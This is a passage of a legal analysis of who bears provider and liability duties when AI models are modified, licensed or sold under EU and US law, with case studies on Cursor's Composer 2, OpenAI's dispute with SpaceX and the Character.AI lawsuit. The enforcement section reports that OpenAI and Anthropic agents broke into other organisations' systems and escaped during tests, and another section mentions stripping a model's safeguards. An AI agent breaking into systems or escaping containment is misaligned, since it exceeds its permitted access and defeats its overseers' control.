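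The Commission also argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and cover them in its own assessment. That is plausible for the removal of safeguards, because the developer can remove them from its own copy and test the result, but much less plausible when a modifier spends tens of millions of dollars on training with data the developer has never seen.

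Compute is also a poor measure of danger, and the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It is a worse measure for modifications than for new models, because making a new model capable takes a great deal of compute, whereas a modifier starts with a capable one. Stripping the safeguards from Llama 3.3, for example, probably took about one billionth of the compute that the one-third rule allows for a model the size of Firm A's.

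The threshold also rises with the size of the original model. If a firm trains a new model with 4×10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. If the firm instead uses the same number of operations to improve a model five times as large, it may have no duties as a model provider, although the improved model is probably more capable and more dangerous.

An earlier draft of the guidelines would have avoided this result. According to Pinsent Masons, the draft set a fixed limit of one third of 10^25 operations for modifying models with systemic risk, however large the original model was. The final version uses that limit only as the fallback.

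The guidelines also don't cover cases where several firms modify a model in turn. If three firms each add 30% of the original compute, the model ends up with almost twice its original training compute. Each firm can argue that its modification was below the threshold, which would leave the first developer as the only provider.

The Commission has some room in such cases, because compute is only an "indicative criterion" for a significant change. It could argue that a company that strips out a model's safeguards and sells the result has significantly changed the systemic risk, even though it used almost no compute. But the Commission writes in its questions and answers that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when their compute exceeds the one-third threshold. A company below that threshold could reasonably rely on this. An anonymous hobbyist who uploads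 such a model might fall outside the Act anyway, because placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission currently expects few modifiers to become providers. The Commission says its threshold looks mainly to the future, when firms may use more compute for modifications, and it may change its approach. It is also looking for other ways to measure capability and may use benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do.

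### The open-source exemption

A developer that publishes its model's weights can avoid some duties, but only if the model does not pose systemic risk. It does not have to prepare documentation for regulators or downstream firms, and if it is based outside the EU, it does not have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because the weights reveal little about what went into the training.

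To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer's licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 doesn't qualify because larger companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement, but the MIT licence that Z.ai uses for GLM-5.2 does. A developer can still verify users' identities for security or forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety without losing the exemption, as long as these conditions are reasonable and don't discriminate unfairly.

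GLM-5.2 may still not qualify, because its training could have exceeded 10^25 operations. Reaching that number would have taken about 42 trillion training tokens, a tenth of what the model would need to reach California's threshold. Even if training used fewer operations, the Commission could designate the model because of its capabilities.

The exemption could have the unwelcome effect of making a small company a provider because another firm did not have to document its model. If the developer of an exempt model doesn't publish its compute and a modifier can't estimate it, the modifier must use the fallback threshold of 3.3×10^22 operations, or about $42,000 of training at Firm A's price per operation.

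### Article 25 and high-risk systems

The Act is clearer about when another firm replaces the original provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning one used in a sensitive area such as recruitment, education, policing or critical infrastructure. Under Article 25, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

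A recruitment agency that sells another firm's CV-ranking software under its own brand becomes the software's provider even if it changes nothing apart from the branding, though the two firms may divide the work differently in their contract. Rebranding a general-purpose model does not make a firm its provider, because the firm has neither developed the model nor had it developed.

When another firm takes over a high-risk system under Article 25, the original provider stops being its provider. Under *Recital 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it should still cooperate closely with the new provider, including by supplying information and technical access, unless it had expressly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The Act has no equivalent rule for a firm that takes over as the provider of a general-purpose model.

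Whether a system is high-risk can depend on what its provider intends it for. Under draft guidance from May 2026, described by Mayer Brown, regulators judge this intention from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, regulators treat those uses as intended.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

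### An outright sale after the launch

Suppose a developer launches a general-purpose model in the EU in 2026 and sells all rights in it to another company in 2027. Neither the Act nor the guidelines expressly settle who the provider is after the sale.

On a literal reading of the Act, the seller is still responsible for the model after the sale. The seller developed the model and placed it on the market, which can happen only once, when the model is first made available. The buyer did neither. If the model poses systemic risk, the seller would have to keep assessing it, securing it and reporting incidents, even without a copy.

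There are reasonable arguments for treating the buyer as the provider instead. The buyer now offers the model under its own name, and the seller doesn't. Under its rule on models supplied outside the EU, the Commission will also treat a firm that did no training as the provider if the model would otherwise have none. But that rule deals with a model's first appearance in the EU. A buyer facing a large fine could argue in court that the Commission had stretched the definition of provider too far.

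Buying the whole company avoids the problem, because the same legal person remains the provider. A buyer of the model alone might also become the provider later if it trained the model further and exceeded the one-third threshold.

The Commission could revise its guidelines to cover sales, just as it used them to cover modifications. Article 25 suggests a good approach, in which the buyer would become the provider and the seller would have to hand over its test results and help the buyer understand them, which New York's 2025 clause did not require. But changing the Act itself would be safer, because guidelines cannot override its definition of a provider.

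### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on other AI systems. The AI Office can request documents, evaluate models and demand corrections. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models launched before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

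The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set dealt with safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after launch. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. A firm that builds on a model could use the channel to complain that the developer has withheld documentation.

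Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or "even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the AI Office was seeking information from both companies about the break-ins, while lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

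The lawyers' doubts come from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

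That argument is hard to reconcile with the definition of placing on the market, because nobody supplies a model to customers when it escapes. The Commission has a stronger case if the model was already on sale, since its provider has duties throughout the model's life. The dispute also matters for transfers, because under the lawyers' reading an unreleased model has no provider until someone launches it.

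In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. These inquiries concern developers' own models, so they are unlikely to settle who is responsible after a sale.

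### The example sale under the AI Act

Firm A trained its model with 2×10^26 operations, twenty times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If Firm A sells all rights to Firm B in the EU before it has launched the model, the sale probably counts as first placing the model on the market, because it puts a copy on a customer's computers. In that case, Firm A is the provider and must assess the model's risks before the sale.

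When a customer of Firm B later finds that the model gives detailed help with attacking a power grid, Firm A still has a duty to reduce the risk but no longer has the model to repair. If someone uses that help to cause serious and irreversible disruption to the grid, Firm A must report a serious incident once it learns of the disruption. The Act covers harm that a model causes indirectly, so, unlike under New York's law, the duty applies even if the model only advised the attacker. Firm B has no duty to report as a model provider unless the Commission treats it as one. Other laws, including the EU's product liability rules, govern compensation for the damage.

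If both firms are American and Firm A clearly excludes the EU in the sale contract, Firm B instead becomes the model's provider when it builds the model into a product and launches it in France. Firm B has the weights and can repair the model, but it depends on the contract for Firm A's training records.

If Firm A licenses the model in the EU, Firm A is the provider. It can repair its own copy, but it needs Firm B's cooperation to repair the licensed one. If Firm A sells only access, it is the provider and has the control it needs to carry out its duties. Firm B could still use its access to distil a smaller model. If Firm B launched that model, it would be the provider, but it would not have to count the compute used to train Firm A's model towards the smaller model's total.

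In the variant, Firm B trains its licensed copy with another 4×10^25 operations. The threshold is one third of Firm A's compute, or about 6.7×10^25 operations, so Firm B normally does not become a provider. At Firm A's price per operation, Firm B could spend about $83 million before crossing the threshold. Firm A presumably remains responsible for assessing the risks of a version that it did not train and may never have seen.

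If Firm B doesn't know Firm A's figure and can't estimate it, the threshold drops to about 3.3×10^24 operations, which would cost only about $4 million. Firm B has used twelve times that many operations, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission, test the modified model, secure it and report serious incidents.

Firm B has the weights, so it can count the model's parameters, but to estimate the original compute it also needs to know roughly how much data Firm A trained the model on. Firm A has a reason to withhold that figure, because doing so could make Firm B responsible for the modified version. Firm B should therefore ask for the figure before it signs the licence.

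## Cursor's Composer 2: a product built on another firm's model

At least one company has probably already passed the threshold in the European Commission's one-third rule, which the Commission wrote mainly for the future. Cursor, an American firm, sells a program in which AI models write and edit software. Customers can choose models from suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic or from Cursor's own Composer series. On 19 March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, which it made by further training another firm's model.

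### How Cursor built the model

In *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor credited the model's better results to "our first continued pretraining run" but did not say whose model it had trained further. By the next day, a user on X had posted a screenshot of an internal model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, the Chinese company that later released Kimi K3. Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed the finding, and co-founder Aman Sanger said that not mentioning Kimi from the start was "a miss".

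According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), Cursor considered two other open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, before choosing K2.5. Cursor first trained K2.5 further on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. On Cursor's own benchmark, K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, where Moonshot had reported 73.0 for K2.5 and Cursor measured 73.7 for Composer 2.

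In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, under an "authorized commercial partnership". According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor's training system changed all the model's weights and uploaded the changes after every step, and Fireworks' computers downloaded them to run the updated model. Cursor therefore controlled both the training and the resulting weights, rather than just buying access to a model.

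Moonshot had published K2.5 under a modified MIT licence that requires large commercial products to display the model's name. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, still described attribution as publicly unresolved two months after the launch. The partnership may have had its own terms, so the public licence might not settle the question. Either way, displaying the name would credit Moonshot without requiring anyone to test the modified model.

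### Estimating the training compute

Robinson defended Composer 2 by pointing to Cursor's share of the work. *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (techbird365, 2026) quotes a post in which he put the base model's share of Composer 2's total compute at only about a quarter. Cursor's own training accounted for the other three quarters. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the quarter as a share of pretraining only, but Robinson's quoted post gives it as a share of the compute spent on the final model.

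Outsiders can't check the figure because Cursor's technical report gives no total. Robinson didn't say whether he was counting operations, chip hours or money. The three measures can give quite different shares if the two firms used different chips, and the laws count only operations.

Moonshot's part can be roughly estimated at 3×10^24 operations, using the same rule of thumb as for GLM-5.2 (6 × parameters in use at a time × training tokens). K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, and Digital Applied puts its training data at 15.5 trillion tokens.

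That is probably too low, because the token figure seems to cover only the original training of Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot developed K2.5, and not any later training. The table's higher estimate assumes that the later training doubled the total. Both columns use Robinson's figure, so Cursor's part is three times Moonshot's in both.

| Training operations | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
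|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's training of K2.5 | 3×10^24 | 6×10^24 |
| One third of that, the EU threshold for modifiers | 1×10^24 | 2×10^24 |
| Cursor's further training | 9×10^24 | 1.8×10^25 |
| Composer 2 in total | 1.2×10^25 | 2.4×10^25 |

### What the thresholds imply

Cursor's training compute is nine times the EU threshold for modifiers in both columns, because the result depends only on the ratio between the two firms' compute. Cursor would still cross the threshold if Robinson's figure were much too high. The threshold is a third of the original model's compute, so a modifier reaches it by doing 25% of the total training, and Cursor claims to have done 75%. Claiming not to know Moonshot's compute wouldn't help Cursor, because the fallback threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is far lower.

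If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor is probably its provider. Moonshot remains the provider of K2.5. Cursor could argue that Composer 2 isn't general-purpose, because the company's researchers describe the model as specialised in software engineering. But they also list answering questions and writing plans among its uses, and Cursor built it on a model with broad abilities.

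It is less clear whether Composer 2 also poses systemic risk under the Act. The higher estimate puts Cursor's own training above the threshold of 10^25 operations, but on the lower estimate the model passes it only if Moonshot's operations also count. The Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", which most naturally includes all the training that went into the finished model. Cursor could object that a modifier should be responsible only for its own part. The Commission's guidelines presume that a heavily modified model poses systemic risk if the original did, but that presumption doesn't settle the question because K2.5 was below the threshold on both estimates.

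The answer determines whether Cursor must meet the Act's safety requirements or only its paperwork requirements. No regulator is known to have ruled on who is responsible for Composer 2.

The American laws are easier to apply. The New York and California laws start at 10^26 operations, and Composer 2 took an estimated 12% to 24% of that in total. Even if the true figure were four times the higher estimate, the model would still fall just short. SB 1047 would not have covered it either, because its fine-tuning threshold applied only if the original model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

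A company accused of putting its own name on someone else's model has good reason to stress how much it added, as Robinson did for Cursor. But under the EU rule, the size of those additions is also the best evidence that the company took over the provider's duties.

I think the EU result is sensible. Cursor chose the data, ran the training and sells the model, and it saw problems that Moonshot could hardly have predicted. During reinforcement learning, for example, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in its code comments, and Cursor changed the scoring in response to such behaviour. Cursor may lack Moonshot's records of the original training. Cursor could test K2.5 before choosing it, but the tests described in its technical report measured coding ability, and a model that is better at finding bugs may also be better at finding security holes.

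### The next models and the new owner

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. Cursor says it built the model on the same version of K2.5 and that 85% of the compute went into its own additional training. The estimates above imply a total of 2×10^25 to 4×10^25 operations, so Composer 2.5 would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold even if only Cursor's own training counted.

Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, using ten times as much total compute. If Cursor meant ten times as much as Composer 2.5, the new model would take 2×10^26 to 4×10^26 operations, enough to make its developer a frontier developer under the American laws. But New York's definition depends on how much compute "the person" has used, so the state might have to rely on its clause about persons acting in concert to count both companies' contributions.

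By then SpaceX was on its way to owning Cursor. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that a partnership agreement in April gave SpaceX the choice of buying the company for $60 billion or paying a $10 billion fee. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX chose to buy in June, a few days after its shares began trading. The purchase closed on 14 August.

Because SpaceX bought the whole company, Cursor keeps any duties it had as the provider of Composer 2. Its supplier contracts also continued, except any that allowed the supplier to end them.

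### OpenAI's threat to leave

Shah and Kalia (2026) report that OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change in Cursor's ownership. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, which gave the longest notice the contract provided for. It also refused to supply new models, including Astra.

OpenAI had worked with Cursor for almost four years and did not accuse it of breaking any rules. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. AI Central's *Access Revoked* adds that Musk had acknowledged in court that xAI, now also part of SpaceX, used OpenAI's models to generate training data. Musk called the practice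 an industry standard.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%, so the loss would have been small. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, customers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. OpenAI would then have dealt with each customer or cloud service rather than with SpaceX.

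In the end OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new end date. SpaceX replaced the Cursor brand with Grok Build on 30 November, and on 2 December OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product and adds newer ones, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement also contains stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies have not published the details, so it is impossible to tell how much OpenAI gained in safety and how much in business.

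Still, OpenAI could review its customer's new owner, threaten to leave and obtain new terms. Moonshot had no comparable power over K2.5, because the model's public licence doesn't depend on who owns the user, and Cursor already had the weights and its own modified version of them. Even if Moonshot had persuaded Fireworks to stop hosting Composer 2, SpaceX could have run the model in its own data centres.

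A supplier that can cut off a customer may not do so for good reasons. OpenAI competes with both Cursor and SpaceX, and Musk had sued it. In June 2025 Anthropic similarly restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding company, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. A regulator that relied on suppliers to police changes of ownership would be relying on competitors' commercial judgement. A better rule would require a supplier of a dangerous model to reassess the risk when a major customer gets a new owner, and would leave ordinary commercial disputes to the contract.

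### Regulating the modifier or the original developer

Cursor's case is unusual because one large company did most of the training on a model that another had published. Williams and colleagues compare ways to deal with anyone who modifies a model. A regulator could impose duties on them directly, require original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, or use gentler tools such as voluntary guidance and clearer liability rules.

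Direct duties could include registering a modified model, testing it, restoring lost safeguards and reporting incidents. Their main advantage is that a regulator could act against the firm that made the dangerous change without going through the original developer. There is a precedent in aviation, where a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft is safe with the change, not just that the wingtips are sound.

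Williams and colleagues are cautious about placing direct duties on modifiers because there are so many of them. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when they wrote, and many appeared to be modified versions of others. Small firms might leave the market or ignore the rules, and regulators would struggle to check every modifier. If many more firms had to produce detailed safety arguments, there might not be enough experts to write or review them. Verifiable cases of harm from modified models were also "surprisingly scarce", though the researchers suggest this may be because harm is hard to trace to a particular modification.

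If the duties fell on original developers instead, a developer might have to test how others could modify its model, vet customers before letting them fine-tune it, or block fine-tuning above some limit. In one example from the paper, the limit is 10% of the original training compute unless the developer makes further checks. Regulators would have fewer firms to supervise, and many large developers already claim to do some of these things.

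But a developer that fears punishment for its customers' changes to a model may forbid useful changes or monitor customers too closely. If a rule covered only the main developer, a firm could evade it by setting up a subsidiary to do the forbidden training. Many of these measures, such as vetting customers, are also impractical for open-weight models like K2.5.

Guidance would cost less and could help a modifier press its supplier for information, but firms could ignore it. Liability rules can cover risks that nobody foresaw, but an injured person may struggle to prove which firm was careless.

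Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and with duties on original developers, then watch whether modified models cause enough harm to justify direct duties on modifiers. They sketch a narrow version of those duties, which would cover a modifier only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reason to believe the risk might now be unacceptable. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much greater ability at dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute. A covered modifier would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that the modifier had reduced it.

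This test would cover someone who removes a regulated model's safeguards in ten minutes, which the one-third rule probably would not. But it might not cover Cursor. If a law regulated only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, K2.5 would be below the threshold on both estimates, and Cursor would have no duties even though its own training took the total above it. A legislator could fix this by checking whether either the original or the modified model is above the threshold.

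The worry about burdening small firms also applies little to companies like Cursor. According to AI Central, Cursor's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to roughly $4 billion in the year before SpaceX completed its purchase of the company. Few modifiers can afford three times as much training as the original developer did, and those that can should also be able to afford safety tests.

Disclosure would be even less of a burden. Cursor's customers learned about Kimi because a stranger noticed a name in a screenshot. European food law requires a business to know where it bought each product and which businesses it supplied, and Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could keep similar records. These records would help a regulator trace a flaw in K2.5 to Composer 2. For customers to learn of the flaw too, the law would also have to require modifiers to name the original model publicly.

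### The example sale when Firm B changes hands

Suppose a rival that Firm A doesn't trust buys Firm B. If Firm A sold or licensed the model to Firm B, it can't stop the new owner from running it, even if the licence lets Firm A end it after a change of control. If Firm B only has access to the model, Firm A can cut it off or demand stricter terms, but that threat is weaker if Firm B can easily switch to another supplier, as Cursor largely could.

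In the variant, Firm B uses 4×10^25 operations, about two to four times as many as Cursor used for Composer 2. Even so, Firm B normally stays below the EU's one-third threshold, which Cursor crossed. To match Cursor's ratio, Firm B would need 6×10^26 operations. That would cost $750 million at Firm A's price and make Firm B a frontier developer in New York as well.

The narrower test from Williams and colleagues could give a different answer. Firm A's model is already regulated, and they suggest that heavy use of compute might begin at a tenth of the threshold that brings original models under the law. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, so a tenth would be 10^24, and Firm B used forty times that. Firm B would probably have to register and show that its version was acceptably safe, which might reveal, before a customer finds out, that the model helps with attacks on power grids. If Firm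 A had sold only access and had to stop or check any fine-tuning above 10% of its own compute, it would have had to examine Firm B's plans before training began.

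## The EU's new product liability rules and the Character.AI licence

The EU's new product liability rules determine which firm has to compensate someone injured by a modified model. They don't let a regulator order a test or demand an incident report, but they define in detail when a manufacturer still controls a product after selling it, which SB 1047 did not do for models.

### What the rules cover

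The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer took every care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but a court presumes the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

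Software now counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, so the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Pure information, such as the text of an e-book, isn't a product, and the directive doesn't mention model weights. A developer could argue that weights are only information until another program runs them. That argument gets much weaker once someone builds the model into a working product, because a product's components can be intangible.

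Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. A power company couldn't claim for a damaged grid, but a patient at home could if the resulting power cut stopped her breathing machine and injured her.

The new rules apply to products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to Jones Day's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. They take effect through national laws, which member states must pass by that date. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having done so, and eight more countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, as having published bills. In a country that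 misses the deadline, a victim may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

### What "manufacturer's control" means

A manufacturer controls a product if it can supply software updates, itself or through another firm. It also has control if it modifies the product or adds a component, or if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. According to the directive's introductory notes, a manufacturer does not consent to an add-on merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it.

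A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from something within its control, namely software, a substantial modification or a lack of updates needed for safety. Suppose hackers find a way to take over a household robot after it is sold. If the manufacturer could have sent a fix and didn't, it is liable for any injuries that result, and the hackers' part in causing them does not reduce what it owes the victim.

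A manufacturer can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Knowledge gained after the launch also counts for as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product. Member states can drop this defence, and Freeman and colleagues note that Finland's bill doesn't include it.

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. The rule has no compute threshold. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. The rule could cover someone who removes a model's safeguards.

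But the reference to the risk assessment could have the odd effect of letting someone who removes a model's safeguards avoid being treated as a manufacturer on this ground. A careful developer will have foreseen that people might do this, and read literally, the definition would then not count the removal as substantial. The person might still count as a manufacturer if they sold the result under their own name.

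### Hosted, licensed and published models

A developer that offers a model through an API can change it for every customer at once, so it keeps control for as long as it offers the model. If the developer leaves a dangerous flaw in place, it can't argue that the flaw appeared only after launch. A customer that builds the model into its own product is also liable, as the manufacturer of the finished product.

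With a licensed copy, the answer depends on the licence and the software. If the developer can send updates, it has some control even though the licensee runs the copy. But under the directive's notes, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if supplying or installing it was beyond the manufacturer's control. So if the licensee does not install a repair for six months, the developer has a good defence against liability for flaws that emerged after the sale, though it would still be liable for a flaw that was there from the start.

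The licence can also extend the developer's control. If the licence allows fine-tuning, the developer has authorised the resulting changes and they are within its control, but they are not if the licensee fine-tunes the model in breach of the licence. A developer could therefore reduce its liability by forbidding modifications, even harmless ones.

Open-weight releases are harder to classify. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes such a model and a company builds it into a product, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects. A firm like Z.ai, which charges nothing for GLM-5.2's weights, may still be acting commercially if it publishes them to attract paying customers. Moonshot has a weaker claim to the exemption for Kimi K3 because the model's licence is more restrictive.

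If the exemption doesn't apply, the definition of control is strangely broad. Z.ai can publish a corrected version of GLM-5.2, which is literally an ability to supply updates, even though nobody has to install it. The model's MIT licence also expressly permits modification, so a court could find that Z.ai had authorised every version that other people make. A narrower reading seems more sensible because Z.ai has no say in what those people do, but expressly permitting modification does go further than failing to prohibit it.

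Control under the directive is therefore a matter of degree. A developer may control whether a repair is supplied but not whether it is installed, or may be liable for one modified version but not another. Two firms can also be liable for the same damage, in which case the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the firm that pays can seek a share from the other under national law.

A contract between the firms can't reduce what they owe the victim, but a clause on fine-tuning can indirectly affect their liability by determining who controlled the change.

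### Google and Character.AI

An American lawsuit raised the question of shared responsibility before the new EU rules applied. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model the company refused to release publicly. In November 2021 they left and founded Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk to invented characters. On 2 August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model. Google also rehired both founders and hired several key employees.

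In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with the app's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. He died five months before the licence, so the licence could not have made Google responsible for his death, and Garcia's claims against Google depended on what Google had done earlier.

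Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of the app. She alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that from 2023 Google provided chips and cloud services that the app could not have existed without. She also accused Google of knowingly helping to distribute a defective product, citing warnings from its own employees that people might read too much into such a model's words.

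The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let both claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* on 21 May 2025. At that stage, a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The judge wrote that Google would not be a component maker if Character.AI had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and taken a substantial part in building its models into the app.

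The second claim required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Routine business services don't count as substantial help. The judge distinguished Google's cloud services from services open to everyone, because Google had allegedly tailored them to Character.AI's needs. A data centre that rents out standard computing power would have a better defence.

The order also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, only a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress failed.

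To be liable for negligence, a defendant must have been in a position to control the risk. The judge found this sufficiently alleged against "Defendants" as a group, without asking what Google in particular could have changed once the app was public. Under the EU's definition of control, a court would have had to answer that question more precisely.

### What the settlement left undecided

Google denied that it had created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role* reports that Google said it had a licence but no ownership stake. No jury weighed that denial against Garcia's evidence. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported on 7 January that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle her case and four others.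 The filing described an agreement "in principle", according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, and the settlements still needed court approval. The parties did not disclose the terms.

The May 2025 order therefore established only that such claims can survive an early attempt to dismiss them. No court decided whether Google had supplied the model or whether the app had caused the death. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not consider what Google or Character.AI had done since 2021 to fix the problems employees had raised. Such evidence might have ended the claim about Google's knowledge before it reached trial.

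The case also did not test whether a firm that licenses a model and hires its makers becomes responsible for the product they leave behind. Under the EU definition, the licence alone would not have given Google control of the app, because Google would have needed to be able to update the app or have a say in changes to it. If Google had earlier supplied a defective model that Character.AI built into the app, Google would have been liable as the model's manufacturer, without any proof of what Google knew.

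Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026) describes another agreement that combines a licence with hiring. Disney would pay $20 million for a non-exclusive perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's technology, and former employees whom Disney had hired would help Character.AI run its platform safely for a limited time. The EU definition deals quite well with this arrangement, because Character.AI would still be in control if it could supply updates through Disney's staff.

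The bankruptcy also makes shared liability more important, because a victim with a claim against an insolvent company may recover very little unless a solvent firm is also liable. Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Shazeer now works at OpenAI, so even the firm that hired the founders has lost one of the people who knew the model best.

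### Borrowing the definition for testing and reporting

A regulator could use much of this definition to assign duties before any harm occurs. Because the definition depends on what a firm can do to the product, it would cover a buyer that has trained nothing, which New York's current law may not do. It would also cover a licensor that can still repair copies on other firms' computers.

A test based on the ability to supply updates would fit some duties better than others. A firm that can update a model has a good reason to keep testing it, because it can act on the results. But being able to send an update doesn't let a licensor see how people use the licensee's copy, so a reporting rule would need to require the licensee to tell the licensor and the regulator about incidents.

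A duty is also harder to share than a debt. A victim can collect all the damages from one firm and leave the firms to argue over their shares. But if a law required both firms to test a model, each might wait for the other, or neither might have all the records and access a proper test needs. A regulator would have to name one firm to run the test and require the other to cooperate.

Under the directive, control depends on the ability to supply updates, so a firm that could send a repair remains in control even if it chooses not to, and it can be liable for the missing repair. This is a good answer to the simplest version of the main objection, which is that a firm might stop issuing updates so that it no longer counts as in control.

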